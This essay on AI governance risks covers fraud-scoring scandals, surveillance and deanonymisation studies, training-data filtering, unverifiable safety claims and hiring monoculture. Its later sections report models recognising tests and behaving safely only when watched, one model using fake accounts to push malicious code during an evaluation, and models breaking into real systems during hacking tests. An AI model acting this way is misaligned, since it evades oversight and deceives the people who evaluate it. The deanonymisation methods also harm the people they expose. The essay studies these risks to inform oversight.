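Anyone could understand this method, and by mid-2017 journalists and a parliamentary inquiry had explained it in public. The government kept using it for more than two years after that, until November 2019, when it faced a case in the federal court. The scheme continued because the people who understood the problem could not stop it.

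The Dutch case supports the same conclusion. The Ombudsman could recommend compensation in 2017 but could not order it, and most families waited years longer. The Dutch data protection authority, by contrast, can demand documents and impose fines. It found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful in 2020 and fined it €2.75 million the following year. Amnesty demanded much more than disclosure. In *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva called for a binding ban on using nationality or ethnicity to score people for fraud risk, and for penalties and effective remedies when officials violate people's rights. Despite the publicity, a Dutch commission was still urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling in May 2026 (NL Times, 2026).

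Disclosure is useful even though, as the objection says, it is not enough. A court can't rule on a nationality category that nobody has told it about, and the Dutch regulator could act only because it had the power to find out. The transparency indexes also suggest that outside pressure can get companies to disclose more. During the 2025 scoring, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each. Wan and colleagues did not measure whether any company then behaved differently, which is what the sceptic wants to know.

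Outsiders have less information about internal deployment and less power over it. Customers can stop buying a product if they dislike what they learn about it, but a model that never leaves the company has no customers. When Booth reported on the OpenAI incident, no law governed the security of internal deployments. If a developer announced that an unreleased model was choosing the training data for its successor, journalists would write about it and other researchers might object, but it is not clear that anyone outside the company could make the developer stop.

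## What dangers follow from collecting too much data?

Over-collection means gathering or keeping more data than the stated purpose needs. A pharmacy that delivers parcels needs its customers' addresses, but it is over-collecting if it also records their religion or keeps the addresses for twenty years in case they prove useful. Because the definition depends on the purpose, sharing data for a different purpose can make it excessive. A tax authority has good reason to know where people live, but if it passes the addresses to the immigration police, the police hold data that nobody provided for immigration enforcement.

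Collecting too much data could contribute to catastrophe in four ways. A government could use linked records for repression. Software could infer what people have kept private. Persuaders could exploit personal details to change millions of people's minds. AI developers who copy the web indiscriminately could teach their models dangerous knowledge. The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others.

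### Surveillance and repression

The most direct evidence that AI surveillance suppresses dissent comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government purchases. They identified the contracts in which police and other security agencies bought facial recognition software. One city's police force ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

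Security agencies bought more of this software in the quarter after local unrest. This makes its effect hard to measure, because the places with the most protests also buy the most software, and a simple comparison could suggest that facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which officials cannot control. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, some weather conditions make local unrest more likely. The researchers tested whether those conditions led to less unrest in places that already had a lot of the software than in places with less of it.

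Where the stock of software was one standard deviation larger (a standard deviation is a measure of how much places typically differ), favourable weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. The same increase in software and cameras combined halved the effect. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which suggests that footage does little for repression until software can search it. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies bought had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run cities.

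The estimate of a quarter has a standard error large enough that the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a half. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. China was already an autocracy, so the study can't show whether the same purchases would help create an autocracy elsewhere.

Two further findings suggest how surveillance could help repression last. Police forces that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, so they depended on fewer people to carry out orders. The companies that won contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software products within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting, so one government's spending on repression helped fund tools that other governments could buy.

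A government can also link records it already has. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share taxpayers' data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A judge found that the IRS had broken the law more than 40,000 times by handing over immigrants' addresses, even when ICE had entered random numbers as the ZIP code, according to a Courthouse News summary that lamplighter (2026) posted as *DC Circuit Rules IRS Data Sharing Plan with ICE Unlawful*. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld an order against sharing the data in bulk, as Cohn (2026) reported in *Appeals court blocks IRS from sharing taxpayer info with ICE*. The order is a preliminary injunction, which holds only while the case continues.

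The courts have not always stopped such plans. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the administration had acted illegally in building a central database of Americans' personal records, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information* (2026). The Supreme Court then let the government bring back what appears to be the same system, a database for checking citizenship, in time for the midterm elections (Law360, *Supreme Court Revives DHS Voter Citizenship Database*). A New York judge refused to stop the health department from sharing data on aid recipients because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. Such harm is hard to show before anyone has misused the data.

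Matching two lists of addresses doesn't take AI, but these cases show that once a government has the records, the main obstacle to using them in a new way is the law, which can change or go unenforced. The law is also weaker for some agencies than for others. The campaign group Privacy International concluded in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* that intelligence services appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, almost entirely in secret, and that Britain exempts its intelligence services from many of the rules on AI.

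### Identifying people from ordinary text

Most people have had some privacy because investigating them would cost too much. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that protection remains by building an AI agent that compiles a dossier on a named person from sources anyone can query online. On intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and locations, AI agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. Some methods were indirect, such as inferring a person's time zone from records of when they edited code.

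A dossier cost about $100, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study. The 89 volunteers who read their own dossiers rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. For one volunteer, the agent had uncovered an affair from the overlapping dates of two relationships.

The volunteers' median estimate was that a dossier would take a person 30 hours to compile. For a city of a million people, that would be 30 million hours, or about 15,000 investigators working full time for a year. At $100 each, the AI dossiers would cost $100 million, and there would be no human investigators who could refuse the job or tell a journalist about it. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview, a facial recognition company, is already testing a similar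 tool, which starts from a matched face and looks for the person's possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts.

Deanonymisation tries to find the name behind an unsigned text, whereas profiling starts with a name. In the newest study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), researchers took 15,136 unpublished, anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, gave them to leading AI models one at a time, and asked who wrote each one. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples for comparison.

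*审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews. Other models did worse, down to 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Fable also identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. These people are unusually easy to identify because a model's accuracy depends on how much of an author's writing was in its training data, and academics and people who post on Reddit more than 500 times a year have written a great deal. Someone who has published little is much safer. Over-collection contributes to this danger because a model learns to recognise an author's style from other writing that its developer copied.

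A success rate of 55% would be of limited use to an attacker who couldn't tell the right guesses from the wrong ones. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether models can tell them apart. Wen and Li generated 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had described themselves online, removed the names, and had models identify the interviewees, in most setups with web search. The best five setups succeeded 47–48% of the time. Of the names proposed by the six strongest search-enabled setups, 18–45% were correct, but this rose to 89–97% for names a model marked as high-confidence. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong answers by keeping only the high-confidence names, though for some models this also means losing most of the right ones.

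Wen and Li had much less success with real interviews. They tried 1,250 anonymised ones and could verify only 43 matches (3.4%), though the true number might be higher because there is no list of correct answers to check against. Earlier experiments have a similar bias towards easy targets. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) correctly identified 226 of 338 technology forum users and wrongly identified 25, for $1–4 each. But all of those users had originally linked their accounts to their real names.

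Even a low error rate matters when someone uses the method in bulk. Suppose a government runs it on 10,000 anonymous critics and gets 2,000 high-confidence names, 93% of them correct. It has found 1,860 critics, but it also suspects 140 other people of writing things they didn't write, and they, like the Dutch parents, may never learn why they are under suspicion.

The available defences are weak. When Wen and Li masked names of people, places and organisations, at least one model could still identify 85% of a sample of interviews that models had previously identified. Telling models to respect privacy cut their accuracy from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes linked anonymous records to real people during harmless tasks, without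 being asked to.

### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

Two experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether knowing someone's personal details helps an AI change their mind. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents, human and AI, received demographic information about the person they debated. When GPT-4 had this information, people who debated it had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without the information. For someone with a 30% chance of moving towards a human opponent, that increase in odds would raise the chance to about 44%.

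Only part of the 81.7% increase came from the personal information. GPT-4 still raised the odds by 21.3% without it, although a difference of that size could easily be chance. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.817 ÷ 1.213) suggests that the information itself raised the odds by about 50%. That estimate is very uncertain, because the plausible range for the 81.7% increase runs from 26% to 161%.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger test, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Personalisation had a smaller effect than either. The successful methods worked by getting models to present more information, and where they increased persuasion, they also made the models less accurate.

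Researchers may disagree partly because they mean different things by personalisation, as *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests. Some give the model a person's age and politics, others a personality profile. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which messages tailored to as many as nine personal attributes did no better on average than one well-written generic message. It also describes conversations in which GPT-4 addressed people's own conspiracy beliefs and reduced them by about 21%, and the effect persisted two months later. That is also personalisation, but the model could respond to what people told it, so nobody had to compile data about them beforehand.

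The claim that personal data leads to mass persuasion has weak support. A government that wanted to sway millions of voters would probably gain more by training a model to persuade than by buying their shopping histories, and a strict privacy law would do little to stop it. That conclusion could change, because most experiments have used only opinions or demographic details, and a model might be much more persuasive with a long dossier. For now, a dossier is more obviously useful for coercion, such as using evidence of an affair to pressure a judge or an election official.

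### Private records and dangerous knowledge in training data

AI developers copy far more material from the web than anyone could read first, and some of it is private. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined a large web-scraped dataset used for machine learning and found CVs that included home addresses, contact details for referees and children's dates of birth. The same indiscriminate copying brings in technical material that could help someone make a biological weapon.

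*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could leave such material out. The filter first searched each document for terms from a list and let through the roughly 91% that contained too few to need a closer check. A small AI classifier then decided which of the rest to remove. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the list caught, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

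O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The models showed no measurable loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but the researchers caution that removing so much text might affect behaviour in ways standard tests miss.

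Filtering is especially useful for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. Retraining usually removes safeguards that a developer added at the end of training, because the model still has the underlying knowledge. The filtered models had little such knowledge to recover, and they withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the best alternative safeguards. A determined group could still retrain them further, but it would need good training material, which may be expensive to assemble.

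Filtering failed when someone supplied the missing information. Filtered models could use a passage containing the answer about as well as unfiltered ones, and an AI agent with web search could find such passages itself. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the topic, helped until an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the material, a person could find it without the model. That is less reassuring if the model can also explain what it finds. Filtering also seems to work only on specific knowledge. Other researchers who removed toxic text did not reliably get models that resisted producing it.

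These models were small and far less capable than the leading ones of 2026. A follow-up, *DETER* (2026), used even smaller models and tested ordinary medical knowledge, so it doesn't show whether such methods work on dangerous abilities at full scale. Most leading developers do some filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but O'Brien and colleagues found that those who had mentioned it publicly didn't say precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

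If a model can lose 8% of its training documents with no measurable drop in performance outside biology, as in the filtering experiment, most users did not need those documents. This partly answers the objection a developer might raise, that a general model is meant to know about everything, so no text is more than it needs.

Private records and dangerous knowledge both enter a model when developers collect data carelessly. A filter for one won't catch the other, because a list of biology terms doesn't detect a child's date of birth. A developer can run both kinds of filter while preparing the data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that removed harmful content and sensitive personal information from the same collection of text. Collecting data more selectively could reduce both problems.

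### Where collecting less would reduce the risk

Surveillance is the strongest candidate for a common cause of present-day AI harms and AI catastrophes. Linked records expose people to abuse now, and a government that wanted to stay in power permanently could use the same records to find its opponents. Deleting the records, or never collecting them, would help against both dangers. It would not be enough, because the severity of the harm also depends on who controls the records and whether a court can stop them, which can't be learned from a single case such as a leaked address.

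Deanonymisation makes the same kind of repression easier, but collecting less data would help less here because much of the text is already public. Lermen and colleagues point out that this text is what makes online communities valuable. Deanonymisation could also weaken a society's defences, because an employee who knows that a company is hiding a dangerous system may keep quiet if a model could identify the author of an anonymous warning.

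Carelessly copying data into a training set contributes to both privacy violations and dangerous capabilities, but a biological catastrophe would also need someone with the intent, skill and materials to cause it. Developers can guard against such a person by monitoring users for misuse, although that means collecting more personal data.

Mass persuasion is only loosely connected to collecting too much data. Limits on collecting personal data would protect people's privacy and make blackmail harder, but the methods that made models most persuasive in the largest experiment would still work.

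## What happens when claims about AI systems cannot be checked?

When AI developers say that they filter dangerous biology out of their training data but give few details, customers and governments have to take their word for it. Outsiders cannot check many other claims about AI either, and a false claim can last for years if the only people able to expose it profit from it.

Developers make three main claims about an AI system: that it works, that it lacks some dangerous ability, and that it will behave safely. Suppose a chatbot answers medical questions well and has enough knowledge to help someone make a pathogen, but refuses whenever it is asked for that help. It works and has behaved safely so far, but the claim that it lacks the dangerous ability would be false.

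The three claims also need different evidence. Testers can find out whether a system works by running it on ordinary cases and counting the successes. To show that it lacks a dangerous ability, they have to try hard to bring the ability out and fail. Safe behaviour is even harder to establish, because it depends on what the system does in rare situations, including when it has no reason to think anyone is watching.

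### Does the system work?

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that debates about AI policy took for granted that the systems worked. People asked whether a hiring tool was fair or transparent, but seldom whether it could pick good employees. Some of the failures described in the paper came from tasks that no software could do, such as telling from a person's face whether they are a criminal. Others came from engineering mistakes, conditions that changed after release, or sellers' exaggerated claims.

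A sepsis predictor sold by Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, shows how long an inflated figure can go unchallenged. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours or days. Epic's model calculated a risk score from a patient's records. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although outsiders had published very little evidence about its accuracy. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared its scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

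Epic had reported that, given one random patient with sepsis and one without, its model would score the patient with sepsis higher 76–83% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis patients, or 67% of them. Doctors had already given antibiotics promptly to most of the patients it caught.

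Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. A different threshold would have traded missed patients against false alarms, but it would not have changed the 63%, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A fairer objection is that Wong and colleagues studied only one hospital system, and the model may have done better elsewhere.

A general-purpose model has no single job to test, so developers report its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences to see whether each one measured what it was meant to. Only 16% came with any statistical test for comparing models, so readers usually can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck. About half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but lacked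 a clear and agreed definition of it. Some used questions from whatever source was convenient. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on its questions is little evidence of how well a model handles awkward numbers.

Models may also have seen the answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, uses a collection of tasks called HCAST to estimate the length of tasks AI can complete. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which are almost certainly in the training data of leading models. It is unclear how many of those tasks METR used for its best-known estimates.

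Even a sound benchmark tests a model outside the setting where people will use it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen et al., 2026) covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have, and assigns each incident one main failure. In 779 cases (59%), that failure was in how people designed, deployed or governed the product, for instance by offering it to children without suitable limits. Misuse accounted for 297 (22%), technical failures of the model for 196 (15%), and privacy failures for the other 59 (4%).

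One example is a companion chatbot that makes a child emotionally dependent over several weeks. No single reply breaks a rule, so a benchmark that grades one reply at a time would not detect the harm. In another example, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore flagged a bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The detector's error was ordinary, but it became serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded.

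These proportions are rough because the two people who coded each incident agreed only moderately about the main failure, and dramatic events are more likely to reach the news than slow ones. Jiao and colleagues also didn't check which of these products had passed a benchmark, so the paper's title slightly overstates what the data show. Still, the counts suggest that most of the reported problems arose in areas that benchmarks don't cover. Monitoring products after release would help, but few companies plan for it, even in medicine. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding that only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had such a plan.

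### Does it lack a dangerous ability?

A single successful test shows that a model can do something dangerous, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. The reliability of a claim that a model lacks an ability therefore depends on how hard the testers tried to find it.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe resulting from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because too few people had answered, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but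 on other grounds, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report.

The claim soon became harder to defend. When Anthropic published another risk report in August, models had already reached the top of its best task-based tests of this ability, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Those tests could therefore no longer show how much further the ability went. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

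Outsiders have similar trouble when a company announces that its model *is* dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was far better at hacking than earlier models and restricted access to it, and sceptics suspected hype. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence. They assessed finding software flaws separately from turning those flaws into working attacks. The leap in building attacks was real and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

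It was unclear whether Mythos was better than older models at finding software flaws. Organisations with access to it reported many more flaws than before, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. If a company spends ten times as much and finds ten times as many flaws, its new model may be no better than the old one. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the spending, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and the same software to search.

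Other outside tests also left gaps. On CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treats this as strong evidence against a large jump. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos Preview could break into weakly secured systems. A bank deciding how worried to be would mainly want to know about well-defended systems, with active monitoring and staff responding to attacks, but the institute left those for future work.

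Outsiders confirmed an important part of Anthropic's claim within about two months, which is better than the hospitals did with the sepsis predictor. They could do this because Anthropic had let some of them use the model. If a company wrongly claimed that an unreleased model was harmless and let no outsiders use it, there might be no public evidence to compile.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

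Suppose testers give a model 10,000 tasks and it behaves safely in all of them. How often might it still fail? If each task carries the same chance of failure, *p*, and the results are independent, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The testers can look for the value of *p* at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

```
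(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000)
p ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%
```

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than 0.03%, because a higher rate would have had a better than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. That rate would still mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number could also be zero, and the tests can't distinguish between the two. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of clean tests, so it would take about 3 billion of them to show with the same confidence that a model fails no more than once in a billion uses.

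Whether 0.03% is low enough depends on the failure. A shop could tolerate a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours that often, but a single successful attempt to sabotage the company that runs the model might be too many. A testing programme that is adequate for everyday harms can therefore be thousands of times too small to rule out a rare action with catastrophic results.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, and real tests rarely are. If the 10,000 tasks are 100 situations, each worded 100 ways, and the wording makes no difference to what the model does, the testers have in effect run only 100 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises to about 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses.

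### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that the model fails as often in tests as in real use. Now suppose that it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and fails at some unknown rate the rest of the time. Only the tests it doesn't recognise can reveal anything about that rate:

| Share of 10,000 clean tests that the model recognised | Tests that count | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Possible failures in a billion real uses |
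|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 99% | 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| All | 0 | No limit | No limit |

In the bottom row, running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because a million tests that the model recognises reveal no more than ten thousand would. Testers also don't know which row describes their situation. Some models remark that a task looks like a test, but a model could recognise a test without saying so.

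In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The issue has since come up repeatedly in assessments of leading models. In March, METR (2026) raised the concern that test recognition might be weakening Anthropic's assessments of Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

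During a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but in October Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of the evaluation. Either would produce the same good results, so a higher score can't show which explanation is right.

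The strongest public check on a developer's claim of safe behaviour also came in October, when METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had argued in that report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, after rating it "very low" in the previous one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring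 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

If METR is right, the claim that these models behave safely currently depends on the claim that they lack certain dangerous abilities. This was partly true a year earlier as well, when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low partly because the models of the time had limited abilities. This argument is reasonable, but it weakens as models become more capable. Safety claims will then have to rely more on evidence about behaviour, which will become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

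As with the sepsis predictor, the company selling a frontier model has a commercial interest in claims about it and holds most of the evidence for them. Outside access was enough to correct Epic's figures because hospital records showed which patients had developed sepsis. Claims about a frontier model's behaviour are harder to check because no record shows what the model would have done if it had not recognised a test. Outside access can expose weak arguments and missing data, as METR's reviews did, but researchers still need better ways to find out how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

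### The case for keeping outsiders out

Companies have serious reasons to limit access. Anyone who can use an unreleased model might leak it or make it easier to steal, and a detailed account of its hacking skills could reveal security flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Some evidence would also help competitors. When Anthropic argued that human researchers, not AI assistance, had produced the gains in Mythos, it described its most direct evidence as the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would have revealed a research advance (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Mythos #3*). A company that believes a faster race is more dangerous can even call such secrecy a safety measure.

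These arguments are weak for a product already in use. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model using its scores and the patients' outcomes. They didn't need its formula, so Epic didn't have to reveal any secrets. The arguments are stronger for unreleased models, but they mostly apply to publishing the evidence. Developers could still show it to a few trusted people who agree to keep parts of it confidential.

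Anthropic has accepted this distinction. In October 2026 it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, suggests that confidentiality need not undermine the findings. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

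In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers can't check the reasoning, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell the models, but a second team of experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, and the public has no way to know.

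The objection about cost is weakened because companies are also harmed by the problems their own checks miss. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find these cases, and the search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the missing transcripts only while assembling records to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its August risk report had also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the automated filters meant to catch requests about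 chemical and biological weapons.

Outsiders can also notice problems that a company's own testers miss. Williams and Scurrell argue that these testers, mostly adult technical professionals, look for the failures they can imagine. A manipulative message that a security researcher would spot at once may look like friendly conversation to a child.

Most of this access still depends on what each company agrees to, and government testing doesn't automatically make the evidence public. The White House announced its own framework for evaluating frontier AI in August 2026 but decided not to release the document, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outside researchers therefore can't check whether the framework accounts for models that recognise when they are being tested.

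## How does concentrated control make failures larger?

A faulty AI system does limited damage if one office uses it and other people can overrule it. The damage grows if thousands of offices rely on it, or if the few people in charge of it can ignore everyone else. In a monoculture, many organisations rely on the same model or supplier, so they fail together. Under concentrated control, a few people decide what powerful systems do.

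Shared faults and concentrated control can exist separately. If ten thousand companies download the same open-weight model, they share its faults, but its developer can't change their copies. A general who alone commanded a fleet of armed drones would have a lot of control, even if nobody else used the same software. A chatbot that one company runs for hundreds of millions of people combines the two.

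### Three employers

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three reject a given good applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. If they all use the same screening system, they all reject the same people, and 100 good applicants in 1,000 get no offer. Each employer's error rate is still 10%, so an auditor who examined them one at a time would see no difference.

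Partly shared mistakes still do a lot of damage. If half of each employer's wrongful rejections come from a flaw common to all three, about 50 good applicants in 1,000 get no offer. Human recruiters share prejudices too, so even without a shared system, more than 1 good applicant in 1,000 would get no offer.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall even when it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. In their model, two firms rank the same candidates and hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own reviewers or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

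A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. One applicant is outstanding and the rest are equally good. A firm's own reviewers recognise her 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's reviewers. The algorithm recognises her 80% of the time, but when it misses her, it misses her for both firms. Each firm's chance of hiring her is:

| | Rival uses its own reviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
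|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewers | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whether or not its rival uses it, so both adopt it. Each firm then has a 40% chance of hiring the candidate, compared with 42% if neither used the algorithm. The chance that either firm hires her falls from 84% to 80%. That chance would be highest, at 92%, if only one firm used the algorithm, but the other firm would gain by switching to it.

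Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers full rankings and doesn't depend on these numbers. Under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leaves them worse off. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice is still better, on average, than its second choice. The other is that the firm hiring second does better if the first firm's ranking was less accurate.

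The loss in the example is small and may also be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the worst possible loss in a related kind of hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Averages give little information about the people whom every employer rejects, though. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated hiring with 60 CVs and 20 language models. Every employer advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, which would justify rejecting them.

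In a second simulation, each employer could hire only one person. When all the employers used the same model, applicants who found work were more likely to get a job they preferred, because the applicants it favoured received several offers and could choose among them. Monoculture can therefore help the average successful applicant even though every employer rejects the same people.

### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

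Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so buying from several companies may not avoid a monoculture. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise only because one wrong answer was more tempting than the others.

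Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two AI answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Hossain and colleagues calculate the equivalent number of independent judges as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. By this formula, the three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges.

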